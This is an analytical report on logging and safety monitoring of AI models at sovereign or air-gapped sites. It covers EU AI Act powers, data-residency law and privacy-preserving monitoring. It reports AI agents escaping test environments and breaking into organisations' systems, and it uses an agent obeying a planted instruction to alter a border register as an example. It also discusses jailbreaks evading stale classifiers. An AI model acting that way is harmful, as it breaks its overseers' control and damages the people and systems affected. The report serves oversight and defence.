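According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12*, a high-risk system must be able to record events automatically over its lifetime. The records must help people identify risks and substantial modifications, and help the provider and the deployer monitor the system. Article 12 lists specific fields only for remote biometric identification, such as face recognition at a distance. Those logs must include the start and end of each use, the reference database, the input that led to a match and the people who verified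 the result. BAUER GROUP's *Record-Keeping*, a company's draft compliance guide, wrongly presents much the same list as the minimum for every high-risk system. For other high-risk systems, the Act lets the provider choose the fields, and Article 12 does not expressly require anyone to record prompts or outputs.

Article 19 requires providers to keep these logs for at least six months, and Article 26(6) requires the same of deployers, unless other law sets a different period. Both duties cover only logs under the organisation's control. A ministry running an air-gapped system controls the logs, so it must keep them. If a hosted service has zero retention and no way to export logs, the provider and the deployer might both lack control of any logs, and it is unclear who would then have to keep them.

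None of these duties applies yet in December 2026. They were due to start for most systems on 2 August 2026, the general date given in KAN's *AI Regulation published in the EU official journal* (2024). *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, moved the start to 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses in the Act's Annex III, such as asylum and biometrics, and to 2 August 2028 for systems connected with the regulated products in Annex I.

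The Omnibus exempts a high-risk system that was on the market before the relevant date unless its design changes significantly afterwards. The exemption covers a whole type and model, so a vendor that lawfully sells one unit in November 2027 can keep selling identical units without meeting the new requirements. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. The ministry's current system could therefore run for more than three years with no legal duty to keep a log, and an unchanged system in a private company could do so indefinitely. Much will depend on whether replacing the underlying model counts as a significant design change, because models change far more often than the software around them.

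### What authorities may demand

The delay affects duties on high-risk systems more than the authorities' powers. The table shows the position in December 2026.

| Provision of the AI Act | What it does | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Articles 12, 19 and 26(6) | Require high-risk systems to support logging, and providers and deployers to keep logs under their control | From 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |
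| Article 21 | Lets authorities obtain documents, and logs under the provider's control, from providers of high-risk systems | From the same dates |
| Article 74 | Gives national authorities powers to inspect systems and obtain documents, data sets and source code | Applies, but most high-risk duties it would enforce do not |
| Article 75a | Gives the AI Office, part of the European Commission, similar powers over certain systems built by the model's own provider | Applies |
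| Article 91 | Lets the Commission request information from providers of general-purpose models | Enforceable since 2 August 2026 |
| Article 92 | Lets the Commission evaluate such models | Enforceable since 2 August 2026 |

*Article 74* requires providers of high-risk systems to give national authorities full access to their documentation and to training and testing data sets. Authorities can obtain source code only if they need it to judge conformity and other checks have failed. According to the European Commission's summary of *Article 74*, authorities can also exercise their powers remotely, though they would have to visit an air-gapped site.

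For general-purpose models, the Commission starts by requesting documents. It can request the documentation that the Act requires and any additional information needed to assess compliance, under the rule reproduced in Springlex's *Article 91 Power to request documentation and information*. If the answers are insufficient, or the Commission's scientific panel warns of a systemic risk, the Commission can test the model under Article 92. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* describes access to the model, including source code, as the most significant part of this power. A provider that refuses can face a fine.

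*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), adopted in July, allows that access to include the model's weights, the infrastructure hosting it, and every level of access that the provider's own employees have. The Commission may also require the provider to disable any logging of the evaluators' activity. This makes sense, because a provider that could see the test questions could train the model to pass them. But the resulting gap in the log would look much like one left by an administrator hiding something. A careful provider would record when the authorised pause began and ended, but not what happened in between.

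### How the Commission has used its powers

The Commission used its power to request information within a month of acquiring it. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers, reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office sent its first requests on 24 August 2026. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives the date as 29 August, but Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* had already reported the requests that week. 29 August fell on the weekend when Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, wrote about the requests on LinkedIn.

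The requests followed a series of security incidents. In July, an agent built on OpenAI's models left its test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic then disclosed that three of its models had broken into the systems of three organisations during tests, according to Boursorama's *Après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations à des dizaines d'entreprises* (2026).

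According to Mondaq, one set of requests covered safety, security, independent evaluations and how companies monitor their models once they are on the market. A second set, sent to more than 30 companies, covered copyright and summaries of training data. Arab 48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) instead links the figure of more than 30 to safety measures. The Commission has not named the recipients, so it is uncertain how many companies had to describe their monitoring.

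Mätzler notes that the requests were titled "Simple request for information". For AI systems under Article 75a, a simple request creates no duty to answer. But model providers would be unwise to assume from the title that they need not answer, because Mondaq warns that ignoring a request risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of global turnover.

Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said on 11 September that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" (Cornelißen, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, 2026). The Commission is also building secure environments to test advanced models itself, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026). On 11 October, Arab 48 reported that the Commission was still reviewing the companies' replies and that the requests did not in themselves establish a breach. None of these accounts describes a fine or a completed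 evaluation under Article 92.

The question about monitoring is the most relevant one for closed sites. A developer with air-gapped customers would have to answer that it has supplied a filter and some documentation and does not know what has happened since. The Commission would learn how much the developer does not know about these sites, but not what has happened at them.

### Power over the developer and power over the site

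Articles 91 and 92 are directed at the model's provider, so the Commission cannot use them to obtain records that the provider does not have. Google could hand over the weights of a Gemini model and the version it delivered to the ministry, but not the ministry's logs. Even with the same access as Google's employees, the Commission could not get data from a server that those employees cannot reach. An evaluation of Google's own copy could show whether the model tends to obey instructions hidden in documents, but not whether it had done so in the ministry.

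A national market surveillance authority, which enforces the *EU AI Act*'s rules on AI systems, can investigate the deployer as well as the provider, inspect premises and demand data. Article 91 gives the Commission no corresponding right to demand logs from a deployer. If the authority cannot get information it needs about the underlying model, Article 75(3) lets it ask the AI Office, which must supply what the Office considers relevant within 30 days.

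Under Article 75a, the Omnibus lets the AI Office in some cases enter business premises, copy records and order a company to preserve data. The preservation power could be especially useful because a site may delete its logs after a week. But these powers mainly cover systems whose provider also developed the model, and the exceptions include critical infrastructure and systems provided by law enforcement and border authorities. The AI Office has authority over deployers only if they belong to the same company group as the provider. If the ministry buys a complete assistant from Google, the AI Office supervises Google and the national authority supervises the ministry. The national authority must assist when an AI Office investigation involves a public authority's data.

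Sovereign clouds create a further difficulty because a local company that only runs the machines is not clearly an "operator" under the Act. The Act uses that word for a provider, product manufacturer, deployer, authorised representative, importer or distributor, as artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 75a* explains. An inspector might therefore have to demand the logs from the ministry, which would have to obtain them from its host. If the host stores them abroad, limits on moving data between countries may complicate the request. The ministry's hosting contract should give it the right to export complete logs.

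The recall that Regnier mentioned has similar limits. The Commission can order a developer to withdraw a model from the market, but somebody at an air-gapped site still has to delete the installed copy. No authority could use the AI Act to check whether a defence ministry had deleted its copy, because the Act excludes systems used exclusively for military, defence or national-security purposes.

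## Data-residency, secrecy and foreign-access laws

Suppose the developer, an American company, asks the ministry for the prompts that led the agent to alter the border register. The ministry's lawyer could refuse on four grounds: the records have to stay in the country, only certain people may read them, an American court could obtain them from the developer, or they are secret. These grounds rest on different laws, though people often call them all "data residency". A way of sharing the records that breaches one law may comply with the others.

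### Four kinds of restriction

A storage rule sets where records are kept, so the developer cannot copy the log to a server in California. If the rule covers only storage, an engineer there may still view the log remotely, but many such rules also cover processing or access. A storage rule does not affect an engineer who reads the log in the ministry's own building.

An access rule limits who may read the records and from where. For example, it may allow only citizens, or only staff working inside the country. Such a rule can prevent a foreign engineer from reading the records on site as well as remotely. The developer can sometimes comply by hiring local staff.

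Some laws on foreign compulsion let an authority demand data that a company holds abroad, and others forbid companies to obey such a demand from a foreign state. Neither kind is aimed at a developer's own request for a log, but they matter to the ministry because once the developer has a copy of its log, the developer's government may be able to obtain it.

Secrecy rules apply to content wherever it goes. If a log quotes a classified document, normally only people with a clearance and a need to know may read the log. Doctors and lawyers owe similar duties to patients and clients, but the law often lets them give a technical contractor the information it needs. In Germany, section 203 of the Criminal Code allows this if the professional binds the contractor to secrecy.

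| Restriction | Copying the log abroad | Reading it remotely from abroad | Reading it on site | Receiving only counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Place of storage | Blocked | Blocked if the rule also covers processing or access | Allowed | Allowed, unless the rule covers telemetry |
| Identity or location of readers | Blocked unless the recipient qualifies | Blocked if readers must be in the country | Allowed for a reader who qualifies | Usually allowed |
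| Foreign compulsion | Not blocked, but the developer's government can demand the copy | Not blocked, but access may count as control | Allowed, and leaves the developer little to hand over | Allowed; only the counts are exposed |
| Classification or professional secrecy | Blocked unless someone with authority releases it | Blocked on the same terms | Allowed for an authorised reader | Allowed, unless the count itself is secret |

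### European rules on transfers

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) does not generally require data to be stored in Europe, but its Chapter V regulates transfers of personal data to countries outside the European Economic Area (EEA). The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national data-protection authorities, treats remote access from outside the EEA as a transfer if it makes the data available to another organisation. A developer outside the EEA therefore cannot avoid the rules by viewing a customer's file remotely instead of copying it.

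Chapter V also offers several ways to make a transfer lawful. An American developer that certifies under the EU-US Data Privacy Framework can receive personal data without further transfer safeguards. In June 2026, the explanatory memorandum to the European Commission's proposed *Cloud and AI Development Act* (2026), which covers computing capacity and public-sector cloud services, still cited this framework as the EU's arrangement for transatlantic transfers. Other developers can sign standard contractual clauses. In either case, the ministry also needs a legal basis for disclosing the prompts and may share no more than the purpose requires.

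It is less clear that a transfer takes place if an engineer reads the log inside the EU, especially if the engineer works for the developer's European subsidiary. Anonymous counts fall outside the GDPR, but a small count, such as "one user in the minister's private office", can identify someone.

Police work falls under stricter rules. When officers use the model to translate seized documents, the EU's Law Enforcement Directive applies instead of the GDPR. Article 39 of the directive allows police to transfer personal data directly to a private company abroad only in individual cases, and only when strictly necessary for a police task. A transfer to help a developer understand a fault in its model would often fail that test.

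### American demands and European barriers

The US CLOUD Act of 2018 requires communications and cloud providers to disclose data in their "possession, custody, or control", even if the data is outside the United States. The requesting authority first needs a warrant, a court order or a subpoena, and generally needs a warrant from a judge to read the content of messages. Mondaq's *European Commission's Proposed Cloud Sovereignty Framework Creates New Compliance Tiers* omits this requirement when it describes the Act as compelling US-based companies to hand over data hosted on their services.

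The CLOUD Act affects monitoring indirectly, by allowing US authorities to demand data that a developer possesses or controls. It does not entitle the developer to a customer's logs or stop it from receiving them. A developer with no copy of the logs and no connection to the customer's system has nothing to hand over. If it copies the prompts to California, it clearly possesses them, and if it can open them remotely, a court may find that it controls them. The more a developer can monitor, the more its government can obtain, so a ministry can reasonably object to monitoring even if it trusts the developer completely.

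Anton Carniaux, Microsoft France's director of public and legal affairs, told a French Senate inquiry in June 2025 that he could not guarantee that French citizens' data would never go to American authorities without French consent. He added that such a transfer had never happened. American authorities have the legal power to demand this data, but there is little public evidence that they have used it against European public bodies.

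EU law restricts compliance with such demands. Under Article 48 of the GDPR, a foreign court's order is enforceable only if it is based on an international agreement, such as a mutual legal assistance treaty, although the company may have another lawful ground for the transfer. Article 32 of the EU Data Act, which has applied since September 2025, requires cloud providers to take measures to prevent foreign governments from obtaining non-personal data held in the EU, such as a network diagram in a prompt, where that would conflict with EU or national law. If no treaty applies, a provider may disclose only the minimum data, and only if the foreign legal system requires a specific and proportionate order, allows a court to review objections, and lets that court consider the interests that EU law protects.

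Article 32 restricts what a cloud provider may give to a foreign government. It does not stop the ministry from sending its own log to a private developer or apply to a ministry that runs the model without a cloud provider. However, a developer that later receives an American warrant for the same log could face conflicting duties.

### France, China and India

SecNumCloud is a security qualification that France's cybersecurity agency, ANSSI, awards to cloud services. Version 3.2 requires providers to store customer data and technical data, such as infrastructure logs, in the EU and to administer the service from there. Customer-support staff outside the EU may perform only listed tasks, supervised from within the EU. To limit the reach of foreign law, the standard also caps ownership by shareholders based outside the EU at 24% of the provider individually and 39% collectively.

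These conditions would stop the cloud provider from exporting its infrastructure logs, and probably counts derived from them, to an American developer. They do not bind the customer in the same way, so a French ministry could still export a log from its own application, subject to the GDPR and secrecy law. The qualification is voluntary for providers, but it becomes compulsory in practice when a buyer demands it, or when the state has to protect especially sensitive data from foreign authorities under Article 31 of a 2024 French law on digital security.

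Article 36 of China's Data Security Law forbids organisations and individuals in China to give data stored there to a foreign court or law-enforcement agency without official approval. Article 41 of the Personal Information Protection Law sets a similar rule for personal information. Fines under the Data Security Law can reach 5 million yuan in serious cases. Neither article directly stops a factory in Shanghai from sending a log to the private developer of its model, because the developer is not a foreign court or law-enforcement agency.

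China's separate data-export rules may prevent an organisation from sending the log abroad. An organisation must pass a government security assessment before exporting "important data", and the regulator counts remote access from abroad as export. Since March 2024, an organisation may assume that its data is not "important" unless an authority has told it otherwise, directly or in a published notice. The export rules do not cover a foreign engineer who reads the log in Shanghai and takes no data home, although secrecy and counter-espionage laws could make such a visit risky. An organisation could usually export plain counts, unless they reveal something the state considers sensitive.

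India has a residency rule specifically for logs. In April 2022 its computer-emergency agency, CERT-In, ordered companies, data centres and government bodies to keep system logs for 180 days within Indian jurisdiction. CERT-In later said in published answers that organisations may also store logs abroad if they can produce them for the agency in reasonable time, although the order's wording seems to rule this out. The aim was to secure the agency's access, so a foreign developer can hold a copy. India's data-protection act of 2023 similarly allows transfers of personal data except to countries that the government restricts. The rules of November 2025 phase in most of the act's duties over 18 months.

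### The Cloud and AI Development Act

The proposed EU act would deal with telemetry more directly than any of these laws. The Commission published it on 3 June 2026, and European Parliament Research's *Cloud and AI development act* (2026), a briefing updated on 18 November, still lists it as legislation in progress. Mondaq reports that the EU aims to adopt it in late 2027. The rules would apply a year after entry into force, which would be around the end of 2028 at the earliest. A public body that had to change its cloud service would then have up to 12 months to move.

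The proposal grades cloud services for the public sector into four "Union assurance levels". Level 1 would normally be the minimum. After a risk assessment, each member state would choose level 2, 3 or 4 for activities that help preserve public order, such as border management and policing. Buyers could depart from the rules in exceptional cases, for example if no suitable service existed. The table summarises the criteria in the European Commission's *Annexes to the Cloud and AI Development Act* (2026).

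| Level | Ownership | Customer data and telemetry | Support | Proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Provider established in the EU; foreign owner allowed | Stay in the EU unless the public body explicitly requires otherwise | May come from outside the EU with safeguards | Provider's self-assessment |
| 2 | Foreign owner allowed if it cannot reach customer data or disrupt the service | Same rule, but data generated by use may not leave the EU "in any case" | Only from within the EU | Independent audit |
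| 3 | No foreign control, unless the Commission has approved the country | As at level 2 | By EU residents and companies free of foreign control | Independent audit |
| 4 | No foreign control of the provider or of its software's development | Sensitive data stays in the EU, with no exception at the public body's request | As at level 3 | Independent audit and the highest grade of cybersecurity certificate |

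Mondaq's *EU's Data Sovereignty Response To US AI Bans* reports the Commission's working assumption that about 70% of existing public-sector workloads fall at level 1, which the article describes as broadly achievable for the large American cloud companies. The Commission expects only about 1% of public services to need level 4. The cybersecurity certificates depend on an EU scheme that does not exist yet, so national schemes would apply until it does.

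To approve a country for level 3, the Commission would have to find, among other things, that that country's laws could neither force a provider to interrupt service nor prevent it from supplying state-of-the-art technology. Commission vice-president Virkkunen has said that the CLOUD Act makes the stricter levels "difficult to reach". The US export directive that led Anthropic to withdraw two models in June 2026 would make approval even harder.

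### What the strictest level would do to telemetry

The draft is inconsistent about telemetry from level 2 upwards. One criterion lets metadata and telemetry leave the EU if the public body explicitly requires it. Another forbids any export of data generated by using the service, which includes the daily number of requests. If a provider sent that number to California with the ministry's written approval, an auditor could accept the provider under the exception or reject it under a literal reading of the ban.

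Level 4 removes the exception for data that a risk assessment has identified as sensitive. If the ministry used Google's connected version of Gemini and had identified its usage counts as sensitive, those counts could not leave the EU, even if the ministry wanted engineers in California to see them. For counts not identified as sensitive, the auditor would still have to reconcile the two conflicting criteria, because a level 4 service must also meet the criteria of the lower levels.

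The annexes suggest that auditors should ask for contracts under which all monitoring and incident response take place in the EU, so keeping the counts on a European server would not be enough. At level 4, outside companies that provide support must also be free of foreign control, so Google's Irish subsidiary could not do the work. A European operator would have to run the service and hold the telemetry.

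The same ministry might still be able to use an American model. Recital 10 of the European Commission's proposal excludes the AI system and its underlying model from the definition of a cloud service. A level 4 cloud could therefore host a foreign company's model without that company receiving any information about its use. It is unclear whether the filter that checks prompts belongs to the excluded AI system or to the cloud's own software. In the latter case, an American developer could not control the filter's development at level 4.

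The proposal restricts remote control more than observation. At level 2 and above, the cloud provider must block any remote feature of foreign software that could materially tamper with or disrupt the service. This would probably cover a developer's remote shutdown feature and might cover a filter that the developer could change at will. A one-way feed of counts would not breach this rule, but it could breach the rules on exporting data.

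A European monitoring company could still read the logs for the ministry. The audit evidence allows data to go to recipients the public body has expressly authorised, but it also calls for contracts that limit the data's use to delivering the service and exclude "any other secondary purpose". Looking for misuse is arguably part of delivering a safe service, but training the developer's next model is not. The monitor could probably tell the developer in general terms how someone evaded the safeguards, but its report would look more like a forbidden export the more of the log it quoted.

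A provider that broke the rules could be fined, and the ministry could claim compensation. But the rules may not cover many sites. Irion (2026), in *The Cloud and AI Development Act Proposal*, criticises the public-order threshold and argues that the act is more likely to preserve the status quo than to reduce dependence on foreign providers. An air-gapped model that a ministry runs on its own servers may also fall outside the act, because the proposal defines a cloud service by broad remote access to shareable resources.

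### A request for forty prompts

Suppose now that the ministry uses an American developer's model in a sovereign cloud that a local company operates. The operator's filter flags 40 prompts from one account as apparent requests for working malware. The operator tells the developer the dates and category but withholds the text. The developer wants to know whether the user evaded the safeguards and whether the method would work on other customers' systems. National law bars exporting the prompts, and some of them quote classified reports.

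The developer should first ask the ministry to preserve the logs, because routine deletion could remove the evidence while the lawyers negotiate. The developer then has four lawful routes.

The ministry can seek authorisation to release the prompts. It can lift a restriction that exists only in its contract by consenting to the release, but a statutory ban needs an exception in the statute, and classified text needs a release from the agency that classified it. The ministry cannot rely on the consent of the people named in the prompts to justify a transfer, because Article 49 of the GDPR rules this out for public authorities exercising their public powers.

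Alternatively, the developer can send a reviewer to the site. The reviewer can read the full prompts and rerun them on the ministry's copy of the model to see whether the failure recurs. To read the classified prompts, the reviewer needs a clearance that the host country recognises. Anthropic's facility clearance in the United States took 18 months, so a developer that applies only after an alarm will probably arrive too late.

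The ministry can also give the prompts to a national authority, such as the country's cybersecurity agency, which examines them and tells the developer what it found. If American prosecutors want the prompts as evidence, they can ask through a mutual legal assistance treaty, but this is slow. A review group appointed by President Obama reported in 2013 that foreign requests to the United States took an average of about ten months.

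Finally, the ministry can remove the secret and personal details and release the rest, if the law treats the edited text as exportable. At 250 words a minute, one person can read forty ordinary requests of 2,000 words each in under six hours, but forty agent records of 500 kilobytes each contain about 3.3 million words and would take 28 working days. Redaction can also destroy the evidence, because a trick that defeats a filter may depend on an odd spelling or a line hidden in an attached document, which an editor may remove without noticing. The ministry should run the edited prompt on its own copy of the model before releasing it. If the model no longer fails, the editor has probably removed something important.

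The times in the table are estimates.

| Route | Likely time | Evidence the developer gets | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authorised release | Days if one office can approve it; months if several agencies own the documents | Full prompts and answers | US authorities can demand the copy |
| On-site review | Days or weeks with a cleared reviewer; possibly more than a year without one | Full text and the result of repeating the requests | No direct comparison with other customers' data |
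| Local authority | Weeks or months | Findings, perhaps with extracts | The developer cannot check the analysis |
| Redaction | Hours for short prompts; weeks for long agent records | Edited prompts and answers | The cause may be in the missing text |

The best choice is probably to combine on-site review with redaction. A cleared reviewer identifies the few requests that matter, and the ministry then writes an artificial prompt that produces the same failure without using any of its documents. The developer can test this prompt in California while the original prompts stay where they are. This works less well for finding out who misused the model, because an artificial prompt contains no evidence about the user's intentions. The ministry or the police would have to investigate misuse themselves.

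### Does residency law forbid safety monitoring?

Residency rules mainly restrict what a foreign developer can receive. None of the rules described here stops a ministry or its local operator from filtering prompts, keeping logs or investigating alarms inside the country, and some laws require logs.

The law does forbid developers from accessing some material. An engineer without clearance may not read classified prompts anywhere. A Chinese company may not export "important data" without an assessment, and a European police force can rarely send case files directly to a private company abroad. The GDPR requires a valid ground for any transfer, but many developers can meet that requirement.

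Elsewhere the barrier is a contract or a purchasing rule. A promise to process data in one region binds the company that made it, and the customer can agree to an exception. The European Commission says it first used its Cloud Sovereignty Framework, a set of purchasing rules, in an October 2025 call for tenders to supply EU institutions. *Sovereign cloud framework explained* (2026) describes 48 criteria and a separate scale that rises to "full sovereignty". A company that scored badly could lose the contract, but a low score would not make its service illegal. SecNumCloud works in much the same way for private customers that have no legal duty to use it.

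People sometimes assume that the law is stricter than it is. An Indian company might refuse to send a log abroad because it has read CERT-In's order but not the agency's explanation. A European ministry might withhold its monthly number of blocked requests under the GDPR, although a total that identifies nobody is not personal data. The proposed Cloud and AI Development Act could make withholding such totals a legal requirement for some cloud services. Under current EU data-protection law, an ordinary ministry can tell the developer which version of the model it runs and how many alarms the filter raised last month, unless it has classified those facts or agreed by contract not to share them.

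## Sending safety information out without sending the data

A ministry that is not allowed to export its prompts can still examine them and tell the developer what it found. A classifier on the ministry's own machines scores each prompt, local staff review those it flags, and the ministry sends the developer only a reduced record of their findings.

In the border-register case, the classifier would read the caseworker's request, the scanned document with the planted instruction, the agent's change to the register and the summary. If the score passed a threshold, the request would join a queue for a reviewer with permission to read asylum files, who would decide whether it was a false alarm, misuse by staff, an attack from outside or a fault in the model. The record sent to the developer might contain only a category, a severity and the model's version. The developer would have to take the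 ministry's word that the classifier was running, unless the hardware could prove it.

### The review load

Harmful requests are rare, so most alarms are false even when the classifier is good. Suppose a site handles 1 million requests a day, 10 of which are harmful, and its classifier catches 90% of the harmful requests and wrongly flags 0.1% of the others. Each day it would raise about 9 correct alarms and 1,000 false ones.

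- True alarms: 10 × 0.9 = 9
- False alarms: 999,990 × 0.001 ≈ 1,000
- Review time at 3 minutes each: 1,009 × 3 minutes ≈ 50 hours

Fewer than one alarm in a hundred is real. Fifty hours of review a day is full-time work for six or seven people, weekends included, and they would never see the one harmful request in ten that raises no alarm. Reviewers who reject about 110 alarms for every one they confirm may also start rejecting alarms too quickly.

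The ministry could raise the threshold, but the classifier would then miss more harmful requests. Adding a second, slower classifier is usually better. If it kept 90% of the true alarms and rejected 95% of the false ones, about 8 true and 50 false alarms would remain, which is less than three hours' work. This calculation assumes that the two classifiers make different mistakes, but classifiers trained on the same examples will often misjudge the same text.

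A false-alarm rate of 0.1% is optimistic for specialist work. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that its classifiers wrongly flagged 1.50% of the chemistry questions in MMLU, a broad exam-style benchmark, and 26.05% of those in GPQA, a much harder one. Exam questions differ from real traffic, and larger classifiers generally made fewer of these errors. At the GPQA rate, a chemical-safety agency with only 10,000 requests a day would get about 2,600 false alarms daily, which would take 130 hours to review. The agency would have to tune the classifier on its own harmless work before using it.

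A classifier that scores requests one at a time misses attacks spread over many requests, just as the filters on a zero-retention service do, so the site also has to search its stored logs. Help Net Security's *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (2026) cites an operation against roughly 50 organisations in which an AI agent delegated tasks to other agents and kept stolen credentials between sessions.

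### Classifiers that go stale

A classifier learns from known attacks, but attackers keep inventing new ones. *JailbreaksOverTime* (2025) trained a detector of jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get round a model's safeguards, on one month of labelled examples. The detector's quality declined over the next nine months. One remedy is to retrain it every week, but people then have to label new examples. The paper found that the detector could also learn from its own labels, because jailbreaks changed slowly enough for it to keep up.

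An air-gapped site that imports updates twice a year and tests each one for a month runs a classifier that is between one and seven months old. The model is just as old, which helps a little because attackers have less need for new jailbreaks. On public services they need new ones partly because developers fix their models against the old ones. At a closed site the old jailbreaks still work on the model, but the classifier can recognise them. New jailbreaks are more dangerous because an employee can read about one at home and try it at work the next day, months before the site receives a classifier that recognises it.

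The site could retrain the classifier on its own traffic without exporting anything, but nine true alarms a day would give it few examples, all from attacks on that site. It would probably do better to import classifier updates monthly and leave the model unchanged. A classifier is usually a much smaller file than the model, and staff can test it on stored logs before switching it on.

Software can also warn staff that the traffic no longer resembles what the classifier was built for. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (2026) tested such a warning system on four classifiers, including Llama Guard and ShieldGemma, which a closed site could run because Meta and Google let anyone download them. The system raised an alarm after the traffic changed in 91.5% of 800 test runs. It also raised false alarms in 5.6% of the paired control runs, where nothing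 had changed. In 86.8% of runs, it detected the change and raised no false alarm in the paired control. That share ranged from 80.5% for a classifier based on DeBERTa, an older language model, to 92.0% for Llama Guard. These figures don't measure how many attacks a classifier misses, but a warning would still give an air-gapped site a reason to ask for an update early.

### Redaction and incident codes

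The ministry can reduce what it sends in several ways. Suppose someone using a visa department account asks the agent for a program that steals a colleague's password. It is one of 12 such requests that week. The table shows what the developer might receive.

| Form of the record | What the developer receives |
|---|---|
| Redacted prompt | "Write a script that sends [NAME]'s password to [ADDRESS]" |
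| Incident code | Cyber misuse, severity 3 of 4, model version 7, not blocked |
| Count with a minimum group size of 20 | Cyber misuse this week: fewer than 20 |
| Count with random noise | Cyber misuse this week: 14 |
| Summary of usage | Nothing, because there are too few similar requests to form a group |

Redaction preserves the most evidence but carries the greatest risk. If software finds 99% of identifying details and its misses are independent, it fully redacts a short prompt with two such details 98% of the time, but a case file with 50 only about 60% of the time. Even a fully redacted file may identify an applicant, because age, nationality and date of entry can be enough without a name. Redaction therefore suits short prompts that a person can check, provided it does not remove the trick that fooled the model.

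An incident code replaces the text with choices from fixed lists. Suppose a record gives one of 16 categories, 4 severities, 64 model versions and 4 outcomes, plus the week of the year. It then contains at most 20 bits of information, less than three characters of ordinary text. An insider smuggling out a 2,000-character page by choosing false codes would need about 800 records, and a release officer would notice that many. But the code can describe only what its designers anticipated. It needs a value for "none of the above", which the developer should watch closely because it may indicate a new kind of attack. The lists should also number known jailbreak techniques, so that the developer can tell when two ministries have encountered the same one.

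Two commercial systems from 2026 send developers records of roughly this kind. In June, Anthropic began keeping customers' prompts to its most capable models for 30 days, to look for misuse spread over many requests. Regulated companies objected. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes its September offer to leave the prompts in the customer's own cloud account, under the customer's encryption keys, where automated systems would search them. The system entered public beta on 23 November.

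*Anthropic introduces zero data retention option for firms using advanced AI* (Metz) reports that customers must still keep prompts and responses for 30 days and that the software runs occasional 15-minute scans of them. When it finds a suspicious pattern, it creates a "Safety Case" with a harm category, a status and the IDs of the flagged transcripts, according to *Anthropic's Claude Misuse Beta* (Abdullahi). The customer's security team reviews the transcripts and reports back. Anthropic gets an alert but cannot open the transcripts. Anthropic has not said how far back the software looks for patterns, and *Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* (Help Net Security, 2026) points out that an attacker could exploit this by spacing out requests.

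Exame's *Empresas poderão usar o Claude sem deixar dados com a Anthropic* (2026) reports that the stored safety data is in a protected format that even the customer's staff cannot read directly. So reviewers probably need their own copy of each transcript, which they can find by its number. The arrangement does not automatically cover data that other Anthropic features store, such as uploaded files and the sessions of its managed agents.

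OpenAI's version is called Private Safety Processing. The company's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) says that OpenAI receives only an alert's category and severity, while the customer gets the full alert. OpenAI can use this information to decide whether to act against an account. A customer that wants to appeal may share more, possibly including the prompts that the system was meant to protect. In the talk *Improving Safety with Privacy*, Tetali, who heads the OpenAI team that builds such systems, lists appeals, incidents and software updates among the remaining challenges.

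OpenAI's documentation also contains exceptions. After written notice, the company may keep flagged content from a particular customer and have people read it, if reasonably necessary to investigate or prevent severe risks. It always keeps images that its software flags as possible child sexual abuse material.

Both companies designed these systems for models that run on their own servers or a large cloud company's. Help Net Security reports that on Amazon Bedrock and Google Cloud, the cloud provider runs Anthropic's safeguards and the data stays in the provider's environment. A local operator could do the same in a sovereign cloud, but an air-gapped ministry would have to run the monitor itself. The companies' announcements give no detection or false-alarm rates, so a ministry could not use them to estimate how many reviewers it would need.

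### Counts, minimum group sizes and noise

Counts reveal less than codes because they combine many events. The ministry might report the weekly number of alarms in each category and replace any number below 20 with "fewer than 20". This minimum group size protects small offices, but readers may still be able to work out a hidden number by subtraction. If one table gives 57 alarms for the whole ministry and another gives 56 for everyone outside the minister's office, the office had one alarm. The ministry would have to withhold the second figure as well.

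Differential privacy protects against such comparisons by adding random noise to published figures. Its definition concerns two sets of records, D and D′, that differ by a single record. A publishing method M satisfies it, with privacy parameter ε (epsilon), if for every set S of possible results:

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S]

When ε is small, the published result is almost equally likely with or without any one record, so nobody can infer much about that record from the result. For a count, the usual method draws the noise from a Laplace distribution centered at zero. The distribution's scale is the most that one record can change the count, divided by ε, and its standard deviation is √2 times that scale.

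Suppose the site has 12 alarms for cyber misuse in a week and publishes the count with noise added at ε = 0.5. One request changes the count by 1, so the noise has a scale of 2 and a standard deviation of about 2.8. The published figure will be within 3 of the true count in roughly three weeks out of four.

Suppose an agent breaks into another ministry's network and sets off a thirteenth alarm. The noise hides the change from 12 to 13, because any published figure is at most 1.65 times as likely with the break-in as without it (e^0.5 ≈ 1.65). A minimum group size of 20 also hides it, because the developer reads "fewer than 20" in both cases. Both methods are designed to hide single records, including this one, which the developer most needs to see.

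Large counts are still useful after the noise is added. The site in the earlier example has about 7,000 alarms a week, so an error of 3 makes no practical difference, and the developer would easily notice if alarms doubled after an update.

The ministry also has to decide what counts as a "record". The example protects a single request. If one person could cause up to 10 alarms a week, hiding all of that person's activity would raise the standard deviation of the noise to about 28. Repeated publication weakens the protection further. Over a year of weekly reports at ε = 0.5, the total ε for someone who appears in every report can reach 26, which provides almost no protection.

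### Summaries of usage

Counts cover only what someone thought to measure. Anthropic built Clio to find unpredicted uses of its models without having people read conversations. A language model first writes a short description of each conversation, leaving out private details (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024). The software groups similar descriptions and discards groups with too few conversations or accounts. A model then gives each remaining group a title and a summary, and another check removes any group whose summary contains private information.

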